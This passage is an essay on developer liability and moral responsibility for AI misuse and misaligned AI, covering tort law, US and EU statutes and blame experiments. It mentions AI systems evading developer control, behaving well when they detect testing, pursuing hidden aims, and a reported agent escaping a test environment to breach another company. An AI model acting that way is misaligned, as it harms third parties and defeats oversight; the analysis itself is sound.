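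A victim normally has to show that the company's carelessness made a difference, not just that its product did. A company that was careless only in leaving out safeguards therefore has a defense if the criminal would easily have got around any reasonable safeguard. That defense is much weaker if the company was careless to release the model's weights at all, because the victim can then compare what happened with what would have happened if the criminal had never had the model.

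The victim must also show that the misuse was foreseeable. Van der Merwe and colleagues point out that many AI experts warn about serious misuse and many developers acknowledge the danger, so a developer would struggle to argue that it was unforeseeable. But they describe foreseeability as a "somewhat nebulous and pliable concept." Judges sometimes call an injury unforeseeable because they think it would be unfair to make the defendant pay. Some courts have openly protected gun makers from liability for foreseeable shootings, partly because they thought such lawsuits would be bad for society or hard for courts to manage. American states have differed from one another in how they treat gun makers, and could easily do the same with AI developers. A developer might then owe damages for an attack in one state and nothing for an identical attack in another, despite being equally to blame for both.

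Some legal scholars would prefer strict liability, under which a developer pays for the harm it causes no matter how careful it was. Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* mostly defends negligence, partly because a model can greatly benefit people who never pay the developer for it. A developer that must pay for all the harm but collects only part of the benefit may hold back a model that would do more good than harm. Under negligence law, courts can consider those wider benefits when deciding whether a release was reasonable.

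Ramakrishnan also thinks negligence covers some careless conduct that the law on defective products would miss. A model can work as its developer intended and still be too dangerous to hand to just anyone. A developer can also fail to protect its model from thieves, to whom it never sold a product.

The threat of lawsuits discourages developers from looking for dangers and telling others about them, which is a serious drawback. If a firm tests its model and finds that it could help a terrorist, the results may be used against it in court. A firm that avoids testing so that it can plead ignorance is no less to blame morally, but it may be harder to prove in court what a firm should have known than what its records show it knew.

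### A user who killed his mother

Most of the early lawsuits over general-purpose AI concern users who harmed themselves. *First County Bank v. OpenAI Foundation* is one exception. The bank filed the suit in a California court on December 11, 2025, on behalf of the estate of a woman whose son had killed her. It alleges that OpenAI's ChatGPT encouraged the son's delusion that she was conspiring against him. Ramakrishnan (2026) cites the bank's complaint but no ruling, so these are allegations, not court findings.

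If the allegations are true, the case is a poor guide to how a court would treat one involving a clear-headed terrorist. The son believed something false about his mother, and his illness may have left him little control over what he did. His choice was not free and informed in Hart and Honoré's sense, so even their principle might not relieve the company of responsibility. The chatbot also allegedly gave the son a reason to kill, whereas Firm A's model would give the terrorist the means.

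Cases like the one against Character.AI, a company that offers chatbot companions, may take a long time to settle the law. A mother sued the company after the suicide of her teenage son, who had used its product, and in 2025 a federal judge in Florida refused to dismiss the case. Ramakrishnan notes that Character.AI and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle this case and four related ones. Parties settle the vast majority of viable tort claims before judgment, and a settlement gives later courts no ruling to follow.

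### When selling a product falls short of aiding a crime

Gun makers have a legal protection that AI developers lack. In 2005 Congress barred most lawsuits against gun makers and sellers over crimes that other people commit with their guns. One exception covers companies that cause harm by knowingly breaking a law about selling or marketing guns. Mexico relied on this exception when it sued several American manufacturers, alleging that they had aided and abetted dealers who illegally sold guns to people buying for Mexican drug cartels.

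In *Smith & Wesson Brands v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos* (2025), the US Supreme Court unanimously rejected Mexico's suit against gun manufacturers. Justice Elena Kagan wrote that aiding a crime means taking part in it with the aim of bringing it about. Mexico alleged that the manufacturers knew some dealers were breaking the law, kept supplying them through distributors and did not impose stricter controls. But Mexico did not identify particular illegal sales that the manufacturers had helped with, and the Court regarded the manufacturers' failure to police the dealers as indifference rather than assistance. Mexico also complained that they made military-style rifles and guns with Spanish names that cartels like, but the Court noted that many law-abiding customers like them too.

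By this standard, Firm A does not aid terrorism merely by selling access to the public, even if it is sure that a few of its customers are criminals. It would be at greater legal risk if it singled out a customer whose plans were obvious and sold that customer more. In *Direct Sales Co. v. United States* (1943), the Supreme Court upheld the conspiracy conviction of a drug company that had kept selling a single doctor far more morphine than he could have used lawfully.

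Congress had ruled out an ordinary negligence suit against the gun makers, so Mexico had to show something much closer to complicity. Their win therefore does not imply that they took reasonable care, though it is good evidence that careless suppliers are not accomplices. The lawyers also argued over whether the choices of the dealers, smugglers and cartel members broke the causal chain between the manufacturers and the violence in Mexico. Mexico's claim had already failed, so the Court did not decide this, and its ruling does not support the idea that later criminals break the chain.

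### "Intervening human actor" and "materially contribute"

New York legislators tried to write a rule about intervening agents specifically for AI. Under the State Senate's initial draft, from 2025, harm inflicted by an "intervening human actor" would not count as a result of the developer's activities unless those activities had made it "substantially easier or more likely" for that person to inflict it.

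The version that passed that year, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), was more demanding. Harm by an intervening human actor would count only if all of these conditions held:

1. The developer's activities were a substantial factor in bringing about the harm.
2. The other person's conduct was reasonably foreseeable "as a probable consequence" of those activities.
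3. Alternative design, security measures or safety protocols could reasonably have prevented or mitigated it.

The first and third conditions resemble what a victim must prove in a negligence case. But it can be careless to ignore an unlikely event. If a release carries a 10 percent chance of a massacre, the massacre is foreseeable and well worth preventing, but few people would call it probable. The clause also left open whose conduct had to be probable. With thousands of potential misusers, an attack by *someone* can be very likely even though an attack by any particular person is not.

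The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) repealed the whole article that contained the clause and replaced it with one that omits the clause. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that Governor Kathy Hochul signed the amendment on March 27 and that the law takes effect on January 1, 2027.

The new article is based on the idea of a "catastrophic risk," which it defines in much the same way as California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), which California's governor approved in September 2025. In both laws, this is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's frontier model will "materially contribute" to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than a billion dollars of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing at least one of these things:

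- giving expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carrying out a cyberattack, or committing what would be a crime such as murder or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

The definition therefore still covers the risk when a terrorist builds the weapon himself. But a cyberattack does not fit the second item if a criminal closely directs the model throughout, because the model then has meaningful human oversight. It is hard to think of a moral reason why a human's involvement should matter in one case and not in the other, especially if the developer could foresee both equally well.

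Both states also exclude some risks. *California SB 53* (2025) excludes the risk from information that people could already get in much the same form elsewhere, unless the other source is also a foundation model, which is a general-purpose model that people can adapt to many tasks. This is a limited version of the defense that someone else would have done it. Firm A could use it if a library book contained the same information, but not if the other source were a rival's chatbot. The exclusion fits Barry's judgment that none of the ten polluters can escape responsibility by pointing to the other nine.

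Another exclusion covers lawful activity of the federal government. State legislators may have just wanted to avoid regulating the federal government. If the exclusion reflected a moral judgment, it would conflict with the argument that a government's authority does not make its supplier less responsible. The last exclusion covers harm from a model combined with other software, if the model "did not materially contribute" to the harm. New York's law does not define that phrase, so a court may have to decide how large a contribution is material.

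These definitions determine which dangers developers must plan for, not who must compensate the victims. New York will require large developers to publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, and will require developers to report serious incidents. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, but the law gives victims no new right to sue. It leaves existing remedies in place and lets a developer argue that someone else was responsible. The final law omits the 2025 version's ban on deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

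### A proposal to shield developers

The Illinois General Assembly's proposed *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026) would have gone much further, protecting developers from liability for "critical harms" unless they caused them intentionally or recklessly. To qualify, a developer would generally have had to publish and follow a safety protocol and publish a report on the model. The bill defined critical harm as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in property damage, caused by certain weapons or by a model that, without meaningful human intervention, did something that would be a crime if a person did it.

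This would have had a strange result. If a careless developer's model helped someone build a weapon that seriously injured 99 people, the victims could have sued the developer for negligence. If the weapon seriously injured 100, none of them could have recovered anything from the developer without showing that it was at least reckless.

The shield did not depend on whether a free agent had intervened. It would have protected a careless developer even if the model had acted by itself, and it would not have protected a reckless developer from liability for a terrorist's actions. So even a bill this favorable to developers did not adopt Hart and Honoré's principle. It would have required victims to prove a higher level of fault, in addition to whatever they had to show about causation.

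OpenAI supported the bill, and a company spokesperson said the bill's approach reduced the risk of serious harm while letting the technology reach people and businesses. Gabriel Weil, a law professor who has worked on bills to increase developers' liability, told Fortune (2026) that the approach was "pretty indefensible" because developers would get almost complete protection in exchange for very little. Anthropic backed a rival bill that would have required developers to publish safety plans and made them liable for certain harms to children.

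The proposed Illinois liability shield never got out of committee, and the Senate sent it back to its Assignments Committee on May 22, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026). On July 6, Governor JB Pritzker signed a different bill, which requires large developers to report risks, according to WGLT's *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026).

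Members of Congress have proposed different changes to the law. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described a draft that would give AI companies a duty of care but override state AI laws. A few weeks later, senators from both parties called for both makers and users to face civil and criminal liability when people misuse advanced models, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*. In October, a House Democrat proposed making it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers.

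### Europe's rule on third parties

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) is less favorable to developers. It treats software developers as manufacturers, who are liable for damage from defective products even if they were not careless. It covers products that companies put on the market after December 9, 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products* (2024).

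Article 13 does not reduce or remove a company's liability just because a third party's act or omission also helped cause the damage. The directive's introductory text gives the example of someone who exploits a security flaw in a product. If the flaw made the product defective, the manufacturer owes the victim full compensation, although national law may let it recover some of the money from the attacker. This reverses Hosein's principle, at least for compensation, because even an attacker's fully free choice does not reduce what the manufacturer owes the victim.

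The victim must still prove that the product was defective, meaning less safe than people are entitled to expect or than the law requires. A defect is fairly easy to imagine if a filter that should block requests for help with weapons fails. It is less clear whether a model is defective if it has no filter and does exactly what a terrorist asks. The directive also does not apply to free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. This exemption would protect a hobbyist who gives software away, but courts may have to decide when it protects a company that releases an open-weight model for free and makes money in other ways.

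### How much AI helps people do harm

Whether Firm A can foresee that people will try to misuse its model is a separate question from how much the model would help them. For example, Firm A may foresee that a criminal will ask its model for help, but if the criminal learns nothing useful, the model does not contribute to the crime.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026), one of the best experiments on biological misuse, found no clear effect from giving novices access to AI. Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 153 novices to work in a real laboratory with either AI models and the internet or the internet alone. About 5.2 percent of the AI group completed a core set of tasks, compared with 6.6 percent of the internet-only group, and the difference was not statistically significant. A further analysis estimated that AI made people about 1.4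 times as likely to succeed at a typical task. But the plausible range ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so the true effect could have been anything from a moderate hindrance to a very large help.

So few people in either group finished all the tasks that the trial could easily have missed a modest effect. It also tested models from mid-2025, and models have become far more capable since then. The results give some reason to doubt that a model from that period would have made a decisive difference to an untrained person. They are weak evidence of what a trained scientist could do with such a model, and even weaker evidence of what anyone could do with a model that Firm A releases now.

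The evidence of AI misuse is better in computer security. In November 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*. Attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or illicitly resold access to other models. The attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent, but the agency did not consider them new in kind. Good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them.

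A developer that releases a capable model now can therefore foresee that criminals will use it for cyberattacks, even if it cannot predict who they will be. Selling access instead of releasing weights may not be enough to control misuse because, as with the illicitly resold access, the person who uses a model may not be the customer the company approved. The company can still shut off access once it notices the problem.

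A victim's neglect of basic security does not excuse a developer that carelessly supplied the attacker, just as a homeowner's unlocked door does not excuse someone who carelessly gave a burglar tools. Many organizations predictably neglect basic security, so a developer should take this into account when deciding how dangerous its model is.

A count of attacks aided by AI should include those that were possible without it. Suppose a criminal could attack 10 companies a month without a model and 100 with one. The model has not given the criminal a new ability, and some of the victims would have suffered anyway, but the developer has contributed to attacks on 90 more companies each month.

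### Why the people of 2080 could not sue

Hardly any of these rules would help someone harmed by Firm A's model in 2080. Under the European directive, victims usually have three years to sue after they learn, or should have learned, about the damage, the defect and who is liable. They also face a final deadline, normally 10 years after the company put the product on the market, or 25 years if they could not sue within 10 because the injury was slow to appear.

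If Firm A puts its model on the European market in January 2027, the right to sue over it would normally end in January 2037, or in January 2052 for an injury that is slow to appear. A person born in 2061 would never have a claim against Firm A. If Firm B substantially modified the model and sold its own version in 2075, a new 10-year period would start for that version, but any claim would be against Firm B.

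Deadlines like these exist because records disappear, witnesses die, and companies and insurers want to know when they can stop setting money aside for old products. None of these practical reasons makes it less wrong to harm someone in 2080 than in 2036. As Ekeli argued about nuclear waste, the date of a foreseeable harm does not matter in itself.

A lawsuit also needs a claimant. Someone born in 2061 cannot ask a court in 2027 to stop a reckless release, though that is when stopping it would do the most good. If a catastrophe killed everyone, nobody would be left to sue, so the firm would in practice owe less than if it had injured one person.

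Even when there are claimants, the firm may not have enough money to pay them. van der Merwe and colleagues point out that a company has no financial reason to prevent damage beyond what it could possibly pay. Suppose Firm A is worth $100 billion and its release carries a 1 percent chance of doing $10 trillion of damage. The expected damage is

0.01 × $10 trillion = $100 billion,

but because the firm cannot lose more than it has, its own expected loss is only

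0.01 × $100 billion = $1 billion.

A developer that considered only its own money would refuse to spend $2 billion on safeguards that would remove the whole risk. Nobody would think its financial interest limits what it morally ought to spend.

Legal rules can also have purposes other than assigning blame. Ramakrishnan mostly evaluates liability rules by how well they prevent harm and preserve benefits, not by what would be just between the victim and the developer. One reason he gives is that the stakes of a biological catastrophe may be so large that preventing it matters more than justice between the parties to a lawsuit. A legislature might make developers pay for misuse because they are best placed to prevent it, even if the criminals are far more to blame. It might also protect developers from some lawsuits to encourage useful research, without believing they are blameless.

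Ramakrishnan and van der Merwe and colleagues all conclude that lawsuits cannot replace rules that apply before a release. This is especially true of harm to distant generations, because a regulator in 2027 can require Firm A to test and protect its model without waiting for a victim to be born.

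## Misaligned AI systems as intervening agents

In one version of the running example, nobody wants the catastrophe of 2080. Firm B's system pursues an aim that neither firm gave it, and people get in its way. Researchers call such a system misaligned. Firm A could still argue that the system itself was an intervening agent that caused the disaster.

This defense faces a dilemma. If the system is not a responsible agent, meaning one that can deserve blame for what it does, then it looks like a cart that someone set rolling, and its makers may have done harm rather than merely enabled it. If it is a responsible agent, its makers still shaped the aims it acts on, which gun dealers do not do for their customers. Either way, Firm A could be in a worse position than if a terrorist had misused its model.

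### Whether an AI system acts freely

Hart and Honoré's voluntary intervention principle applies only to a later act that is free, deliberate and informed. An AI system could plausibly meet the last two conditions, at least in the sense that matters for predicting its behavior. It would do so if it compared several ways to disable a power grid, predicted how each would affect the people who depend on the grid, and carried out the one that best served its aim.

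Whether the system acts freely is harder to assess. Nobody is threatening it, but courts also discount the choices of very young children and people who are insane, probably because they cannot properly weigh moral reasons or control themselves accordingly. A system might predict that we would call its plan murder without this affecting what it does. Philosophers disagree about whether psychopaths who are like this deserve blame. So a system could plan better than any human and still be no more responsible for its actions than a very young child.

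Legal status does not settle whether an AI system can be an intervening agent either. *Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) explains that American law treats an AI system as property, with no rights or duties, so nobody can sue it. But Roman law denied legal personhood to slaves, who were as capable of right and wrong as their masters.

### Carts and tigers

If the system is not a responsible agent, we can apply Barry and Øverland's test of whether an unbroken process connects something the developer did to the harm. Suppose Firm A trains a system and runs it on its own computers, and the system takes control of a chemical plant and opens the valves. The training is a relevant action. It sets the system's parameters, which determine the signals that open the valves, and no human decision interrupts the sequence. Firm A therefore seems to do harm, as Sue does when she removes the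 rock holding a cart at the top of a hill.

If a customer had ordered the same attack, Barry might say that Firm A only enabled it. A developer could thus commit a more serious kind of wrong when its system attacks people unprompted than when it attacks them on a criminal's orders.

This result is open to doubt for two reasons. Barry and Øverland designed their test for carts rather than software, and in the running example Firm B extends the system and switches it on. If a soldier's decision to fire makes an arms seller an enabler, Firm B's decision to use the system might also make Firm A an enabler. The comparison with a cart therefore counts more clearly against Firm B than against Firm A.

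Unlike a cart, a tiger looks for a way around a rock in its path, and it pursues aims that its keeper never gave it. Mukherjee and Chang note that when an animal hurts someone, the victim sues its owner or keeper. Under the *Restatement (Third)*, the owner of a wild animal must pay for the physical harm it does even if the owner was careful. Nobody thinks an escaped tiger's choice of whom to attack relieves its keeper of responsibility.

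Like a tiger keeper, a developer may foresee the kind of harm that could happen without knowing when, or to whom. But the developer creates its system, whereas the keeper did not make tigers dangerous. However, people have long experience with tigers, while a new AI system may behave in ways no one expected. An AI system may also behave well because it has detected that it is being tested, which a tiger won't do.

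The rule about wild animals applies to whoever owns or keeps the animal at the time, so in 2080 it would apply to Firm B. Firm A is more like a breeder who creates a stronger kind of tiger and sells it to a zoo. The breeder can reasonably expect the zoo to build a fence, but that is a poor excuse if the breeder knows that the zoo is careless or that nobody yet knows how high the fence needs to be.

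### People who do not know what they are doing

Criminal lawyers call a nurse an innocent agent if she injects a patient with poison that she believes is a painkiller. The law treats the poisoner who swapped the vials as if he had given the injection himself.

This doctrine fits a criminal who orders an AI system to rob a bank, but it doesn't fit misalignment, because the roles are reversed. The poisoner knows about the poison and wants the patient to die, and the nurse does not. With a misaligned system, the system has the harmful aim and the developer doesn't know about it, so Firm A is not a murderer who acted through a machine.

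The nurse is still a useful comparison in one respect. Her act does not break the causal chain, even though she is intelligent, acts on purpose, and could have refused to give the injection. Firm A therefore cannot prove that an AI system broke the chain just by showing how intelligent it was or how many options it considered.

### Parents and employers

Suppose that AI systems in 2080 can weigh moral reasons and deserve blame when they ignore them. A system that knowingly killed people would then meet the conditions of Hart and Honoré's principle. Blomberg's argument that two people can both be fully blameworthy for the same killing is a reason to doubt that this would clear the system's makers. The makers also helped determine what kind of agent the system became, which is more than giving it an opportunity to kill.

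Parents do this too, and we seldom blame them for crimes their adult children commit, which presumably supports Firm A's case. But parents usually have little reason to expect that their child will kill anyone, and only limited influence over the child's character. When this isn't so, they lose that excuse. If parents spend fifteen years teaching their son that outsiders deserve to die, and he later kills one, they are partly to blame even though he is an adult and knew what he was doing.

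A developer has far more control over an AI system than a parent has over a child. It chooses what to train the system on and which behavior to reward. It can test thousands of copies in different situations and start again if it dislikes the results. It can also choose never to release the system, while parents eventually have to let their children live independently. Still, parents know from their own lives roughly what human beings are like, and a developer may have no comparable understanding of what it has made.

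The comparison with parents favors Firm A more as time passes. A system that had spent decades revising its aims in light of its own experience would owe much less of its character to its original training. If it were also a responsible agent, Firm A would have about as strong a defense as this scenario allows. That defense would be weaker if Firm A had designed the system to revise its own aims and had no idea where this would lead.

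Employers can owe compensation for wrongs that their employees commit at work, even when the employees are fully responsible. *Insuring emerging risks* (2025) suggests that American courts could plausibly extend this rule to AI agents that act for their designers or users. According to Mukherjee and Chang, Roman law similarly made a master liable for a slave's business dealings, fully if he had ordered them and otherwise up to a limit.

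But an employer may owe money without having done anything wrong, so the rule is a poor guide to blame. Unlike AI systems, employees arrive with their characters already formed, and victims can sue them as well as their employers. Mandagere (2026) explains in *You could be liable for not using AI* why this second difference matters in English law: one person can be vicariously liable only for a wrong committed by another person, and an AI system is not a legal person.

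### Manipulators

Philosophers who write about free will have invented cases that come closer to what a developer does. Derk Pereboom's are the best known, and Buckareff (2025), in *Direct Manipulation Undermines Intentional Agency (Not Just Free Agency)*, sets them out. In all four, Professor Plum decides to murder Ms. White for selfish reasons:

1. Neuroscientists press a button just before Plum starts to deliberate, which makes his reasoning selfish enough to ensure that he decides to kill her.
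2. Neuroscientists created Plum and programmed him to reason selfishly much of the time.
3. Plum's family and community trained him rigorously to reason this way.
4. Plum is an ordinary person in a world where earlier causes determine everything that happens.

Pereboom thinks Plum is clearly not responsible in the first case. He finds no difference between any case and the next that could make Plum responsible in one but not the other, so he concludes that Plum is not responsible in the fourth case either.

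Some philosophers reply that Plum is responsible even when manipulated, while others look for a difference between the cases. Buckareff argues that when the neuroscientists press the button, Plum doesn't act intentionally, because what happens depends on another agent's intentions in the wrong way. He compares this to a case where a neurophysiologist reads someone's intentions and decides whether to produce the bodily movements that match them.

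Buckareff's reply covers only the button case. It might apply to someone who altered an AI system's internal activity during a task, but ordinary training is more like programming Plum or raising him.

The neuroscientists who programmed Plum to commit a murder are to blame for it, whichever side is right about his own responsibility. They are the only ones to blame if he is not responsible, and if he is, the fact that they made him sophisticated enough to deserve blame does not excuse them.

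The comparison fails for Firm A because the neuroscientists know that their work will lead to a murder, whereas Firm A doesn't know this about its system and would be horrified to find out. However, Pereboom also says that Plum would be no more responsible if the manipulator were a machine that had come into existence by chance. If so, Plum's excuse does not depend on anyone having wanted him to kill. A misaligned system might have the same excuse even if its makers never intended a killing.

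### Aims that nobody intended

Firm A did not intend the system's aims, so it is not to blame in the way that Stringer is for getting Mouzone killed. But the lack of intent does not weaken the causal link between the firm and the harm. Suppose a company trains delivery drones by rewarding them for speed, and they learn to fly at head height through playgrounds because it is quicker. Nobody at the company wanted this, but its training produced the habit. A terrorist's hatred usually doesn't come from the company whose product he uses. In this respect, a developer is more closely connected to its system's unintended aims than to the aims of a customer who misuses the system.

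How much a developer's lack of intention excuses it depends on what it did to find out whether the system had dangerous aims. A developer that saw signs of such an aim in its tests and released the system anyway has almost no excuse, and one that skipped the tests has little more. A developer that looked carefully and found nothing has a much better excuse, if it had good reason to trust its tests.

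It also matters which firm's training produced the aim. If Firm A's model was harmless and Firm B made it dangerous by rewarding it for making a profit by any means, Firm B bears most of the blame for the aim. But Firm A also passed on its training method. If that method tends to produce systems with hidden aims, the fault originated with Firm A, even if Firm B trained the dangerous system decades later.

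### The responsibility gap

Some philosophers worry that nobody would be responsible for what a misaligned system does. Andreas Matthias named this problem in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004). In outline, the argument runs:

1. People are responsible for a harm only if they had enough control over what caused it and could have foreseen it.
2. The makers and operators of a machine that learns cannot fully control or predict what it will do.
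3. The machine is not responsible for what it does.
4. When such a machine causes harm, therefore, there may be nobody who is responsible.

Matthias thought it unrealistic to expect society to give up these machines, so he concluded that it would have to face the gap.

The argument relies on treating the inability to predict a particular act as an inability to foresee harm. Suppose a system does something dangerous against its instructions once in every million tasks, and a firm's customers give it 10 million tasks a day. The firm should then expect

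10,000,000 ÷ 1,000,000 = 10 dangerous acts a day.

An AI developer can foresee that its system will go wrong on some tasks, even if it can't say which ones. It also controls whether to offer the system at all. If it knows that it cannot predict the system's behavior, that is a reason for caution.

Mukherjee and Chang propose that courts trace responsibility back to people by treating features of an AI system as evidence about the humans behind it, without supposing that the system has a mind. Courts would use the system's pursuit of goals as a proxy for intent, its ability to predict as a proxy for foresight, and its safety features as a proxy for the care that people took. This is promising for safety features, since a system that nobody can shut down is good evidence of careless design. It seems less promising for intent, because a misaligned system's goals are by definition not the ones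 its developers intended.

Neither reply covers a firm that took every reasonable precaution and still caused a disaster. Kiener (2024), in *AI and Responsibility*, argues that such a firm would be responsible in one important sense. He starts with Bernard Williams's example of a lorry driver who kills a child through no fault of his own. It would be callous for the driver to shrug and say the death had nothing to do with him. Kiener thinks the child's parents are entitled to an answer from the driver, in which he explains what happened, assures them that he took care, and acknowledges his part in the death.

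Kiener claims that people are answerable for a harm if they caused it and had an obligation to guard against harm of that kind, even if they were not at fault. He supports this with John Gardner's idea that a reason does not "evaporate" when we fail to do what it requires. A parent who should take their children to the beach today but can't should take them tomorrow, or at least apologize. Similarly, the driver had a duty to guard against accidents, and after an accident the next best thing he can do includes answering to the people he has hurt. But David Shoemaker thinks the driver is not answerable, because the accident does not reflect any judgment that the driver could defend or has reason to change.

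If Kiener is right, a harmful AI system will usually leave too many responsible people rather than too few. In one of his examples, Carol, an engineer, designs a self-driving car that speeds up when its sensors detect a clear road, but the sensors sometimes mistake a gap in the fog for a clear road. Dan, the owner, has fitted fuel-efficient tires that grip poorly on wet roads. The car speeds up in fog, skids and crashes. The crash would not have happened without both the software and the tires. In Kiener's view, Carol and Dan are both answerable, and so is everyone else whose work contributed, although those who contributed more may have a stronger obligation to explain themselves.

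Kiener makes an exception for backups that never come into play. If Dan's settings cause the crash, but a fault in Carol's backup system would have caused it otherwise, only Dan is answerable. Likewise, if a rival's system would have caused the catastrophe a week later, Firm A would still have to answer for it and could not point to the rival, who would not be answerable.

Many people who worry about a responsibility gap want much more than answerability. According to Kiener, a blameless driver can fulfill the duty to answer by saying something like "I did my best, but I failed." That doesn't settle who should compensate the victims, and it gives nobody a reason to punish the driver. A gap in blame could therefore remain after a disaster that nobody could have been expected to prevent.

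The idea still applies to Firm A. Its founders won't be around to answer questions in 2080, but they can write down now why they are releasing the model, what their tests found and which warnings they rejected. If they would be ashamed to let the victims read this record, they should probably not release the model.

### How people judge an AI that robs a bank

The experiments by Carro and Lagnado suggest that most people do not assume there is a responsibility gap. In the first, 50 people read about a user who asks an AI system to "generate money quickly." The system decides on its own to hack hundreds of bank accounts. On a scale from 0 to 100, participants gave the AI an average causal rating of 80.4 and the user 42.2. They also blamed the AI more than the user (78.4 versus 45).

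The second experiment varied how much the AI decided for itself. When the user explicitly told it to hack the bank, the causal ratings were 62.2 for the AI and 82 for the user. When the user only asked for money, they were 79.5 for the AI and 50.9 for the user. When the user just talked about his political projects, and the AI decided both to seek money and to steal it, the ratings hardly changed, at 78.1 and 48. Participants evidently cared whether the AI chose to commit the crime, but not whether it chose the goal that the crime served.

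But they did not treat the AI quite like a person. Carro and Lagnado also swapped the roles, so that an AI asked a man to make money quickly and he decided to hack the bank. The man received a causal rating of 92.7, compared with 79.5 for the AI when it had made the same decision.

A further experiment added the developer and used two stories. The first, judged by 81 people, was the one about a malicious user and a developer that had ignored its own test results. In the second, judged by 78 people, the user only asked for money and then went grocery shopping, and the developer had not tested the system properly.

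| | User orders the hack: cause / blame / foreseeability | AI decides to hack: cause / blame / foreseeability |
|---|---|---|
| User | 85.7 / 87.5 / 71.3 | 38.1 / 36.4 / 25.1 |
| AI system | 54.3 / 49.2 / 53.5 | 73.3 / 68.5 / 60.5 |
| Developer | 77.9 / 77.8 / 80.8 | 81.8 / 82.2 / 61.7 |

Participants did not judge the developer more leniently when the AI made the decision than when a malicious user did. Its ratings for causation and blame were slightly but not significantly higher, and participants blamed it significantly more than they blamed the AI. They also thought the developer who had not tested properly was less able to foresee the theft than the one who had ignored its test results, yet they blamed both about equally. So participants did not excuse the developer for ignorance it could have avoided.

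When the AI decided to hack the bank, adding a developer to the story lowered the user's causal rating from 50.9 to 38.1, even though the new story also criticized the user for leaving the AI unsupervised. In another experiment, the user's rating fell to 25 when the story described the AI as two components, a language model and a tool that carried out its plans. This looks like the mistake of treating responsibility as a fixed amount to be divided among those involved. But participants did not make that mistake consistently, because adding the developer left their ratings of the AI much the same.

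These intuitions are about one fictional theft, and the developer was careless in both stories, so we do not know how people would judge a developer that had tested its system well. None of the stories included someone like Firm B or a delay of fifty years.

### What English lawyers expect courts to decide

The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales* considers harms that nobody causes deliberately. The taskforce, a panel of lawyers and academics led by a senior judge, published the final version of this legal statement on July 7, 2026, according to Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026). Courts have decided very few cases about AI. The statement does not bind them, but lawyers expect it to be influential.

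The taskforce thinks it "highly likely" that a developer or deployer would be liable for harm that an AI system causes by acting autonomously, "unless acts of the kind in question were unforeseeable." But it thinks a developer would be liable for misuse only in unusual cases, such as when the system was obviously dangerous or the developer should have stopped the misuse and didn't. It compares the developer to a knife manufacturer, who generally isn't liable when a criminal stabs someone, because the criminal's independent decision is likely to break the causal chain.

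English law, as the taskforce describes it, therefore treats Firm A more leniently if the last agent is a terrorist than if it is a misaligned system. This fits the dilemma well. Freshfields explain that the taskforce recognizes that an AI system's autonomous acts resemble human decisions, which might suggest that they also break the chain of causation. But if they did, the law might have nobody to hold responsible. That is a good reason to make developers pay damages, but it isn't evidence that they are to blame.

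The taskforce also compares an autonomous AI system to a child. Mandagere reports that a child's act does not usually break the chain of causation, even if the child acts deliberately and voluntarily. A young child is a better comparison than an adult child, because a young child can make real choices while someone else remains responsible for supervision. But children generally become more responsible as they become more capable, and AI systems may not. A system could become too capable for its supervisors to control without ever becoming an agent we could fairly blame.

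Greater autonomy also has an uncertain effect on liability. According to Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems*, the taskforce thinks a developer is more likely to be liable the more its system can do without human input. Yet A&O Shearman's *AI liability* reports that the taskforce also expects courts to struggle to impose liability on providers of highly autonomous systems unless the law develops further. Such systems can behave in ways nobody intended or predicted, which makes it harder to prove that a developer should have foreseen the harm.

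Victims may also find it hard to prove what caused the harm if nobody can reconstruct why a system acted as it did. The taskforce suggests that courts could interpret the evidence in a victim's favor when the developer should have kept records and did not. Courts might even accept proof that the developer's carelessness materially increased the risk, as they have when science could not establish what made someone ill.

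### What developers already foresee

The taskforce's view depends almost entirely on what counts as an act "of the kind in question." If the kind is "an AI system poisons a city's water in 2080 to free up electricity," no developer could have foreseen it, but developers have been warning for years about the broader kind, "an AI system does serious harm in pursuit of an aim that nobody gave it." The broader description makes more sense because the reasons to test a system and limit what it can do don't depend on the details of any one disaster.

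According to Penningtons Manches Cooper's *AI liability enters the real world*, OpenAI reportedly disclosed in July 2026 that an AI agent had escaped from a controlled test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, an AI platform, without direct human instruction. After such an incident, a developer could hardly claim that an unprompted attack by an AI system on a third party was unforeseeable.

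California's frontier AI law requires large developers to plan for catastrophes in which a model evades their control, as does New York's from January 2027. A developer that has written such a plan would struggle to argue that this kind of catastrophe was unforeseeable.

Firm A might still have a defense if it had tested its model thoroughly and found it safe. It could then reasonably say that it did not expect *that* model to turn against anyone. This would be harder to say about the systems Firm B later built with Firm A's method if Firm A's own researchers had expected later systems to be the dangerous ones.
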